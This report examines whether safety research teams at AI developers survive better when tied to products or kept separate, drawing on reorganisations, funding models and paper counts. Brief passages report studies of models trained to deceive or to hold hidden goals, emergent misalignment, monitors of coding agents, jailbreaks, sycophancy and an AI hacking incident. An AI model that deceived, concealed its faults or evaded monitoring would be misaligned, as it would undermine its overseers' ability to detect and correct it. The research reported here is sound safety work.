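# Safety research inside AI developers: do teams tied to products last longer than separate teams?

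## What is integrated safety research, and what is standalone?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to make them behave as people intend. Universities and non-profit institutes do some of it, but much of it happens inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies train frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and sell products based on them. Their safety researchers can often study a model before its public release, which few outsiders can do.

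In an integrated arrangement, a developer's safety researchers work on the models it is about to ship and report to the leaders responsible for those models. In a standalone arrangement, they form a separate team with its own leader and research questions, apart from the groups that build and ship models. Many real cases fall between the two. In a mixed arrangement, a separate research team produces results that are used in a required step of training or release, such as a test that a model must pass before launch.

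The difference shows when a company comes under competitive pressure, meaning pressure to cut costs or delays because rivals may ship first or win customers. Suppose a rival releases a better model, and a developer decides to move a hundred people onto its own next one, some of them from safety research. Its managers may take staff from the separate team and spare the people who test the next model, since the launch depends on their work. Or they may reassign the testers, because a manager in the product organisation can do that quickly, while breaking up a separate team usually takes a decision at the top of the company. It is therefore unclear which safety work would still be going a year later.

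Supporters of each arrangement tend to worry about different failures. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both cases. A central team's warnings can pile up without anyone acting on them, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. Putting specialists in biology or computer security next to the engineers brings them closer to the models, but then no single team sees all the risks together, and regulators, reporters and staff can no longer point to a named team that made a decision.

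### Five features of each arrangement

Integrated and standalone teams differ in their reporting line (the chain of managers who set a team's priorities and budget), funding source, choice of research questions, freedom to publish, and release authority (the power to delay or stop a model's training or launch). The usual pattern is as follows, though individual teams depart from it.

| Feature | Integrated | Standalone | Mixed |
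|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Leaders responsible for a product or the next model | A research leader who answers to top management | A research leader, with duties towards the people who run releases |
| Source of budget | The product's or model's own budget | A separate budget, sometimes a reserved one | A separate budget, plus resources for the required step |
| Choice of questions | Problems in the next model come first | The team sets most of its agenda | The team sets its research; the release schedule sets its tests |
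| Freedom to publish | Narrower, since results concern products not yet on sale | Usually wider | Wide for research, narrower for tests of unreleased models |
| Release authority | Runs through the manager who owns the launch | Often advice only | Comes from the required step |

An integrated team uses money and compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) from the project it serves, so its share grows and shrinks with that project. A standalone team needs senior leaders to renew its share. A company can offer a reserved budget, which is money or compute promised in advance and protected from other uses, but the protection lasts only if the company keeps its promise. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* recounts that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to safety research under a new team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a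 year.

A team that sets its own agenda still needs the latest models and some knowledge of how colleagues trained them, so distance from the model builders can limit which questions it studies, even without formal restrictions. Staff at Google raised this worry in August 2026, when they learned that their team would leave Google DeepMind. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they feared they would lose access to the work of the people developing Gemini, Google's main family of models, and so be unable to ask the right research questions.

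Freedom to publish depends partly on a company's norms. Practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) said that publication norms that everyone consistently follows helped their work. A standalone team can often publish more easily because its papers seldom describe a product the company is about to sell. Some teams have their own outlets. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, Anthropic listed separate websites for its alignment science group and for its frontier red team, which probes models for dangerous abilities.

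Authority over releases depends least on where a team sits in the organisation. A developer can give a separate team a veto or give an embedded team no say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares developers' safety frameworks, the published rules on which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it must have at given levels of capability. Under Anthropic's framework at that time, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved relevant decisions to train or deploy models and oversaw whether the policy had sufficient resources. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that could challenge management, but the company's leaders could decide without it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to remove that override. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch independently of the executives.

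### Joining a product group or joining model training

An integrated safety researcher can work in a product group or in the group that trains models. In a product group, the researcher works on one application, deciding for example how a chatbot should answer a user in distress or which requests a filter should block. The underlying model already exists, so the researcher relies on instructions, filters and limits on use. A researcher in the training group works earlier and can change the training data or method, which affects every product that uses the model. Product groups face pressure from revenue and current complaints, while training groups face pressure from the date of the next training run and the scores of rival models. The training group is probably more likely to address a hazard that no customer has met yet, provided it could plausibly appear in the next model or two.

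Google made two such moves in 2024 with its "responsible AI" teams, the company's name for groups working on the safety and social effects of its systems. In a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the teams in Google's research division were moving to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, a central group where Google was investing more in testing. Trust and Safety is closer to products and users than Google DeepMind is, though it serves the whole company rather than one product.

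A later change at Google fits neither pattern. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September for the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that some members asked to transfer to research teams that were staying, and Google refused. Google said the move would bring its responsibility teams "closer together" and help them inform the safety of its models. It had also justified the earlier move towards the model builders as bringing people closer. An announcement of "integration" is therefore of little use without knowing whom the team reports to and which models it can reach. By those measures, the 90 people are now separate from the model builders, like a standalone team, but they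 report to a policy division instead of a research leader.

### How close each kind of work sits to a product

Of all safety research, work on training methods is the most closely tied to products. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Testing before release is nearly as close, because it is part of the launch schedule. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards.

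Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is further from products. It may explain a failure in a current model, but much of it is basic science. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. Its long-range part concerns systems more capable than any now on sale, so it can't be tied to a current product. Research on social effects is harder to classify. How chatbots affect their users is a question about products, but the answer may be a reason to change a feature that customers like, and companies have housed such research in very different divisions. Google's responsibility team did this kind of work, including monitoring chatbots' psychological effects, and also tested for nuclear, biological and chemical risks.

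In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research". Z.ai, a Chinese developer, placed its Safety Center in the product category. OpenAI listed subteams and projects ranging from dangerous-capability tests to interpretability, but did not sort them into these categories.

A research topic can also become tied to products within a few years. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. None dealt mainly with controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, meaning inclined to act against their developer's intentions. By 2026 OpenAI had a practical use for control because it relied on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with some independence. It was running a monitor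 over its internal coding agents to flag actions that conflicted with a user's intent or company rules.

### The four parts of continuity

Continuity is how far safety work persists. Its four parts are the team itself, the team's staff and computing power, the questions it studies, and its authority. Each can end while the others continue.

Suppose a company has a team of twenty that studies how to detect when a model conceals its mistakes. The team has a fixed share of compute and must approve every model before launch. The company then dissolves the team. Fourteen of the twenty join the group that trains models, where they run the same detection tests on every new model, and the head of training may not launch a model until it passes. The other six resign, which ends the team's long-range project on models that do not exist yet. A newspaper could accurately report that the team had closed,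 even though most of its staff remain, its work on current models continues, and a failed test can still stop a launch.

Suppose instead that the company leaves the team in place. The twenty keep their name, leader and website, and they publish more papers than before. But a new rule lets executives launch a model after "considering" the team's report, and the team's computing jobs now wait until the product groups have finished theirs. The team has not closed, but it has lost its authority and depends on leftover compute.

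This second case is close to what organisational researchers call "decoupling", in which a company's policies and formal structures do not carry through to its actions and outcomes. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes decoupling at technology companies, based on interviews with 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics. Many of these staff had established reviews, documents and tools, but the practices often failed to change the direction of products, partly because the staff had no authority over those products. The interviewees worked in AI ethics more broadly, not only at frontier developers, but the same mechanism can operate wherever one team gives advice and a different group decides.

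Staff can also take their knowledge to another employer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Andrea Vallone founded a research team at OpenAI and led its work on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence, before joining Anthropic's alignment team. OpenAI lost a staff member, but her move may not have been a loss to the field as a whole.

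### Why the record is hard to read

Reporters cover the closure of safety teams but rarely their survival. They are also more likely to notice when a standalone team closes, because it has a name, than when a manager moves embedded researchers from safety tests to product features. Press coverage therefore probably makes standalone teams look more fragile, compared with integrated ones, than they are. Even a reported closure can be disputed. OpenAI denied disbanding the team in TNW's article, though it agreed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work.

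Differences in team size also complicate the comparison. A team of five can disappear when one manager leaves, while a department of a hundred is more likely to shrink. In an invented example, 40% of small teams and 10% of large ones close in a given period, whether standalone or integrated. If 80% of standalone teams are small but only 20% of integrated ones are, the expected closure rate is 34% for standalone teams (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%) and 16% for integrated ones (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). Standalone teams would close about twice as often even though the arrangement made no difference. Only a handful of real cases are known, too few to rule out an effect of this kind.

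Leaders also tend to leave at about the time of a reorganisation. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes how Johannes Heidecke's exit in July 2026 coincided with a new reporting line for OpenAI's safety teams. At Google, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) appeared about three weeks before the news of the responsibility team's move. The dates alone don't show whether a leader's exit left the team without anyone to defend it, a planned reorganisation prompted the leader to go, or outside pressure caused both.

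Companies rarely publish headcounts and compute budgets, which could clear up much of this. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI gave no staff figures to a Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint carried, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. Anthropic objected that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company was far too low, because safety was "not siloed into one function". That may well be true, since job titles do not reveal who does safety work when it is integrated, but for the same reason outsiders would not notice if the number fell.

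Other attempts to find staffing figures have also turned up few. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers for the technical headcount of their safety teams, Z.ai answered "10+", while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information, covers just over 30 influential people at a company of roughly 4,500. Developers have also become less open in general. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

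Some researchers count papers instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Such counts show which topics researchers write about publicly, but they depend heavily on researchers' freedom to publish. They can miss methods that an integrated team puts straight into a model without writing them up, and may include many papers from a standalone team that nobody in the product organisation reads.

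## Why might product-linked research be easier to fund, and what does it leave out?

Safety research that improves a product can recover part of its cost, for example by making a chatbot more reliable or preventing a failure that would drive customers away. Research without such a use depends on leaders who want it for other reasons, such as concern about AI systems that do not exist yet. A team tied to a product can therefore usually justify its funding more easily when budgets tighten. It loses this advantage if the product is discontinued or if the team's findings would hurt sales.

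### A simple funding rule

Suppose a company's leaders review every safety project once a year. They estimate its commercial return, *p*, which includes both extra sales and avoided losses. They add *v*, the value they place on the project for any other reason, in the same units. They keep the project if

*p* + *v* ≥ *h* × *c*

where *c* is the project's cost and *h* is the hurdle, the least value they accept per unit of cost. At *h* = 1 a project only has to be worth what it costs. Competitive pressure raises *h*, because the same people and chips could help the company catch up with a rival, so leaders demand more of every other use.

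Two hypothetical projects each cost 10. The product-linked project has *p* = 14 and *v* = 1, while the standalone project has *p* = 2 and *v* = 11.

| Situation | Value needed | Product-linked project | Standalone project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little pressure (*h* = 1) | 10 | 15, kept | 13, kept |
| Strong pressure (*h* = 1.4) | 14 | 15, kept | 13, cut |
| *v* falls to zero (*h* = 1) | 10 | 14, kept | 2, cut |
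| Company drops the product (*h* = 1) | 10 | 1, cut | 13, kept |

The standalone project fails once the hurdle passes 1.3, and the product-linked one once it passes 1.5. They fail at different points because their totals differ, 13 against 15, regardless of how each total divides between *p* and *v*. If leaders put the standalone project's *v* at 13 instead of 11, both would fail at the same point. A higher hurdle therefore singles out standalone research only if leaders under pressure also start to discount *v*. This is plausible, since sales figures are easier to defend in a budget meeting than a judgement about distant risks. If leaders counted only half of *v*, the standalone project would be worth 7.5 and would fail even at *h* = 1, while the value of the product-linked one would barely change.

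As the last two rows of the table show, a standalone project can lose its funding when one or two senior people leave or change their minds, while a product-linked project can lose it when the company changes its product line. Fast-moving competition makes such changes more likely.

Computing power is the clearest example of how competing uses make safety research harder to fund. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, meaning work on stronger models. In the paper's starting case, capability research gets 50% of the compute, customers 45% and safety research 5%. Gan quotes a company filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, a safety project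 costs the developer whatever the chips would have earned elsewhere. Anthropic also warns in the filing that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Lending safety researchers chips that can't serve customers would cost it little.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. They find that when the industry's fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to the review of earlier models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms have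 more trouble keeping to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

The hurdle probably also differs between companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. If companies behave similarly, a developer in third place will cut research with no quick return before the leader does. But the players had no customers or boards to answer to, so the game is weak evidence of how large the difference would be.

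Competition can also raise *p*, which favours product-linked research. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates.

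Frontier developers supply models to other businesses and also run their own chatbots, whose faults embarrass them directly. They therefore probably have a stronger incentive to fix visible faults in their own chatbots than to do work that mostly benefits their business customers. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic language and bad advice, but excludes catastrophic risks. Companies have little comparable reason to compete on reducing those risks, since customers cannot easily tell which of two models is less likely to cause a disaster.

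### How a safety method became a standard part of the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that found a commercial use. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and a common formula turns the scores into the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

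P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Engineers then adjust the language model by trial and error so that it writes higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

The method addressed a safety problem. People often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI system, and a system that follows a badly written goal may do something harmful. Comparing two answers is much easier than specifying a perfect one. Jan Leike, who later co-led a safety team at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped write the 2017 paper that introduced the modern form of the method.

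The same training also made models far more useful. A model that only predicts text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. After training on human choices, it tends to answer the question. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams call this gain in helpfulness the method's largest benefit to companies in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. The method also makes chatbots less likely to offend users. In terms of the funding rule, a project that had depended mainly on *v* gained a large *p*, which gave companies a strong reason to fund it whatever their leaders thought about long-term risk.

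One variant of human feedback replaces many of the human judgements with judgements by another AI system. Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, has a model assess answers against written principles. This saves human labour and works on current products. In debate, a proposal from the same line of research, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. Debate is meant for a time when people can no longer judge an AI system's work unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight, and it had no product to pay for it. Delaney and his co-authors expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use, because these would bring returns sooner and more reliably.

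Commercial success also left a flaw in place. Ilan Strauss and colleagues cite a study in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* which found that models trained on human preferences tend towards sycophancy, meaning they agree with users too readily. This is probably because people sometimes prefer a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. A product team that measures success by user ratings may not see this as a fault. Someone has to check the answers against a standard other than user approval, and that work is harder to justify commercially than the training itself.

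Human feedback is a poor basis for generalizing, because it is famous for having found a use, and safety projects that a company cancelled before they found one are much harder to identify. But it does show that *p* can change a great deal within a few years, so a company that judges early research only by its present return may cancel a method it would later have wanted.

### What three companies published

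The count that Delaney, Guest and Williams finished in September 2024 indicates how research was divided between types at that time. They looked for papers on "safe AI development", which they defined as technical work that makes large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a public archive of research papers, and put each of the 80 papers they found in one category. The last column below summarizes their view of the commercial case for each category.

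| Area of research | Papers | Share | Commercial case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: better ways to train on people's preferences | 31 | 39% | Strong: more helpful, less offensive chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability: explaining a model's internal computations | 19 | 24% | Indirect: attracts researchers, may lead to better models |
| Robustness: reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Strong: opens up higher-stakes uses |
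| Safety evaluations: tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | Good: supports claims that a model is safe |
| Power-seeking: whether AI systems try to gain resources or influence | 3 | 4% | Weak: remedies may make systems less useful |
| Honest AI: accurate reports of what a model believes | 3 | 4% | Strong, if the techniques work |
| Safety by design: new kinds of AI that are safer from the start | 2 | 3% | Weak: distant and uncertain returns |
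| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | 3% | Moderate: helps with privacy and reputation |
| Model organisms: models deliberately trained to have a fault | 1 | 1% | Weak: may alarm the public |
| Multi-agent safety: risks when AI systems interact | 0 | 0% | Mixed: useful, but blame is hard to assign |
| Control: limiting harm from a model that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Limited: may allow wider use of such models |

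The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. Three of them have a fairly direct commercial use, but the fourth, interpretability, does not. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and his co-authors suggest that the company's values and history may explain the area's large share. If so, one company has supported interpretability research because of *v*, without a matching commercial return.

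They based their judgements on three incentives: reputation, regulation and usefulness. A company with a good reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and avoids the damage of a public failure. Regulation, or the prospect of it, gives companies a reason to fund research that helps them comply. Research is also useful to a company when a safety technique makes the product better. In effect, they estimated *p* but not *v*, because they left out the personal values of leaders and employees. They did so because they could not tell how these values would affect the choice of topics, and thought that companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

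A company can have incentives to avoid research on model organisms, which are AI models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. They serve the same purpose as the mice biologists study when experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous. For instance, researchers may train a model to deceive and then test whether standard methods remove the deception. Anthropic researchers did this in 2024 and found that the deception generally survived. Such a result is useful to the field, but it may prompt new rules, and a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company knew how its products could fail.

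The count is incomplete. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the paper, Arthur Conmy wrote that the count missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output and listed examples. A co-author of the paper replied that the search had covered only papers that a company linked to on its website or whose titles contained certain keywords. Companies may also keep robustness research secret, since publishing a defence can help attackers. The ranking of the largest areas is probably sound, but the difference between an area with one paper and an area with three means little.

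### Did the forecast hold?

Delaney, Guest and Williams predicted that model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design would remain neglected, because they did not expect companies' incentives to shift strongly. But they thought Anthropic might continue with model organisms anyway, and that multi-agent safety would become more relevant as companies built AI agents. They expected companies to do somewhat more research on honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and also on control if outside researchers showed that it was promising.

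The forecast for model organisms has been the least accurate. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. This fits the exception the forecast made for Anthropic, but OpenAI researchers did related work the same year. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, and studied why the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. They found an internal feature linked to the misbehavior and could largely reverse the misbehavior with a few hundred good examples.

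OpenAI's study suggests that the forecast missed the commercial value of detecting and repairing this kind of damage, since businesses often retrain a developer's model on their own data. A deliberately faulty model is bad publicity if it only shows that something can go wrong, but developers can also use it to test a repair that customers need.

The evidence on multi-agent safety supports the forecast, but it runs only to March 2025, eight months after the papers in the earlier count. Strauss and colleagues put single-agent and multi-agent safety into one category and found company research on it "notably absent", despite a boom in applications. Control moved in the direction that Delaney and his co-authors thought possible. OpenAI, for example, has a monitor for its internal coding agents.

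Safety by design is furthest from any current product. It includes attempts to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay below a set level of risk, which would probably require moving away from today's methods of building models. This proof-based work had £59 million from a British government research agency by 2024, so it did not depend on companies. A few published papers could show that companies had taken up the topic, but a lack of papers would not prove that they hadn't, since they might be working on it privately.

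Commercial incentives also often delay safety research, which is another reason to expect a gap in long-range work. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so research done early protects more than the same research done late. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of the shift at the start, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% under full-speed development to 51%. These figures rest on assumed levels of risk and are not predictions. The model also has a regulator choosing the timing, whereas a company following its own returns would often do more of the research later, because customers pay most readily for fixes for failures they have already seen.

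### Harms that products cause after release

Closeness to products does not fully explain which research companies fund, because they publish little about what happens when people use those products. In a collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers, after adjusting for shared authorship. But the companies' work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only about 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms after release, compared with 6% of university papers.

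Companies published much less on some topics than on others. In the figures below, each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the paper's authors.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI research | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
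| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar effects on users | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Universities published a little over twice as many papers as companies overall. The two groups published almost the same number on accuracy, and universities published more than six times as many on misinformation. Customers will pay for accurate answers, but they are less likely to pay a company to study how its product spreads falsehoods among other people. None of the papers on effects on users examined addiction or people's relationships with chatbots, although lawsuits had already raised both issues. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use every day.

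These numbers come from a search for particular words in titles and abstracts, so they miss papers that use other terms. They also leave out internal studies. Companies can see how people use their products, which outsiders mostly cannot. Strauss and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. The first is that published evidence of harm can reduce sales or be used against the company in a lawsuit. The second is an intellectual tradition that treats the model itself, and the chance that it may one day act on its own, as the main danger.

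The second explanation raises almost the opposite concern to that of Delaney and his co-authors, who worried that companies would neglect long-range problems. Both concerns can be right. Companies may support some long-range work because their leaders care about it, and some product work because it makes money, while neglecting harms that don't interest their leaders or reduce sales.

The commercial return on a study can be negative. Suppose a project costs 10 and would probably show that a popular feature makes some users dependent on the chatbot. Removing the feature would lose the company 4 more than it would save in complaints and legal costs, so *p* = −4. Even at *h* = 1, leaders would have to value the study at 14 for other reasons. In an integrated team, the manager who decides whether to run the study may also be the one whose revenue is at risk. A separate budget helps in this case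 because the team can start the study without asking that manager.

A more recent and much larger count, *Whose Safety?* (2026), examines 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and measures the share that concerns safety or ethics by conference and year. It does not sort papers by company, so it cannot update the comparison above, but it does show why shares matter more than totals. The NeurIPS conference accepted 1,898 of the papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so a topic could nearly triple its number of papers there without increasing its share.

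### Would companies have paid for it anyway?

Product-linked research may be easy to fund because a company would do it anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company gains commercially from safety work, through a better brand and fewer lawsuits, but gains less from each further dollar. It therefore spends on safety until the next dollar earns the same there as it would on capability. If a charity or a dedicated employee then supplies more of the same work, the company needs less of its own, and total safety effort stays about the same.

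By this reasoning, support from safety advocates makes the least difference to the projects with the most secure funding. In the earlier example, the product-linked project survives even with *v* = 0, so nobody needs to argue for it on safety grounds. Such arguments can save only the standalone project. The post therefore favours work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research and policy advocacy.

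It adds a second, slower feedback mechanism. Visible failures worry companies and governments, so they put more into safety. As failures become rarer, concern fades and the effort falls again. The post treats the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI system hacked into a company, as a shock that sharply raised commercial incentives for safety. If this is right, budgets for product-linked safety rise after incidents and shrink in quiet periods, even if the underlying danger has not changed. A model that hid its faults well would trigger no response. The post also suggests that some safety work could do harm by preventing the warnings that would lead to stronger rules, but this depends on failures staying small enough to recover from.

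The post concedes that some companies may spend more on severe risks than their commercial interest requires. It also concedes that people who care about those risks may do the same job better than others would, especially where a superficial fix could produce a model that merely appears safe, and that the adjustment can be slow and uneven. These concessions weaken the claim that commercially useful work has almost no effect, because two people with the same job title are not perfect substitutes.

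A stronger objection concerns new techniques. Its main idea comes from *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, though it was not written as a reply. The paper separates two ways to make a developer's systems safer: persuading the developer to give up more usefulness for safety, and inventing better techniques so that the same sacrifice yields more safety. Extra work of a familiar kind may only replace what the company would have done, while a better technique changes what each dollar achieves.

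To illustrate the difference, suppose a company spends *S* on safety and each unit of spending buys *a* units of protection. If every 1% improvement in protection is worth the same to the company, its benefit is *b* × ln(*aS*). The company chooses *S* to maximize *b* × ln(*aS*) − *hS*, where *h* is again the hurdle. This gives *S* = *b*/*h*, which does not depend on *a*. With *b* = 10, *h* = 1 and *a* = 1, the company spends 10 and gets 10 units of protection.

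If a donor pays for 3 units of the same work, the company cuts its own spending to 7 and protection stays at 10, as the forum post describes. If researchers instead find a technique that doubles *a*, the company still spends 10 and protection rises to 20. This gain can outweigh the effect of stronger competition. At *h* = 1.4, the company spends only about 7.1, but the better technique gives it about 14.3 units of protection.

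The result changes if the company has a fixed target. Suppose it wants exactly 10 units of protection, enough to pass a customer's test or avoid bad headlines. With the better technique it can reach that level by spending 5. It has no reason to go further, so protection stays at 10 and the savings may go into capability research. The objection therefore holds only where companies want as much safety as they can afford, rather than just enough to satisfy someone else. No published budget shows which case is more common. Routine filtering of offensive answers seems closer to a fixed target, while security against model theft seems closer to the other case because the loss would be so large.

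Redwood Research sees a similar limit in its own reasoning, which works well for a developer that shares the researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, or one that lets concerned staff choose which safety measures to adopt within a fixed cost. It works badly when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then chooses whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces danger most. A cheaper and better technique can go unused because nobody outside the company knows to ask for it.

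Researchers inside the company have an advantage because they can often see which measures would be practical, ask for them, and check whether managers carried them out. If the company needs their skills, the risk that they will resign gives managers some reason to agree. Researchers who work on the next model are well placed to press for measures against current problems. But if no product has yet revealed a danger, they would first have to persuade the company that it exists, and much of the evidence is likely to come from research that no product funds.

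## What do people doing this work inside companies report?

In three interview studies, researchers asked people who do safety or ethics work inside companies how they get things done. The answers mostly fit what we would expect if product-linked work is easier to fund, which is that these people get furthest when they help a product. None of the studies directly compares integrated teams with standalone ones, and nearly all the interviewees worked on "responsible AI" or "AI ethics", which includes questions such as whether a system treats some groups unfairly. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues did the earliest interviews, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) supplemented their interviews with about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews while companies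 were hurrying to put generative AI into their products.

| Study | Interviews | Period | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* | 26, at 19 organisations | Late 2019 | Staff in engineering, product management, policy, law and other functions, 21 of them in the US |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Before June 2023 | Mostly current or former ethics staff of technology companies; four worked in machine learning without an ethics role |
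| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, at 8 companies | February to July 2023 | US engineers, product and project managers, and applied researchers |

The first and third studies left out people who only did research, who make up most of a standalone safety team. The interviews are therefore better evidence about staff who advise product groups than about standalone teams. The samples may also be skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

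### Which structures helped and which got in the way

In 2019 much of this work had little structure. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked alone rather than in a team, and 11 volunteered for the work outside their official jobs. Their organisations most often acted only after bad press or legal pressure. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models already being prepared for release.

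The interviewees said nobody knew whose job the work was. They said managers judged staff by revenue, clicks or new users, which seldom captured the value of preventing harm, and performance reviews often left the work out entirely. They also said people who raised concerns were more likely to be heard if they were senior or well connected.

The structures that helped included review boards, a route for taking problems to management, and ways of holding teams to their promises. Interviewees also valued research groups that spread knowledge of problems through the company, and specialists inside product groups. The list therefore favours neither separate nor integrated teams. All of these structures make the work depend less on one person's persistence. But more structure did not always help, because rigid incentives at some organisations discouraged people from dealing with problems they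 had already identified.

Rakova and colleagues then took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted a very strong form of release authority, in which people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, could stop a system and no other consideration could override the decision. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, so their recommendation reflects what such people want and is not evidence that the arrangement has worked.

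### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

By the time of the second study, more companies had dedicated staff, and coworkers were mostly friendly to them. Ali and colleagues still found three barriers to getting anything changed.

The first was the priority given to product launches. Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff who needed a new dataset or a fairness test sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for it. One former employee of a large company said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams were under pressure to launch. Teams were more receptive to advice at the design stage, when it could still shape the product. Many asked for it only after they had trained the model, when any serious change meant a delay.

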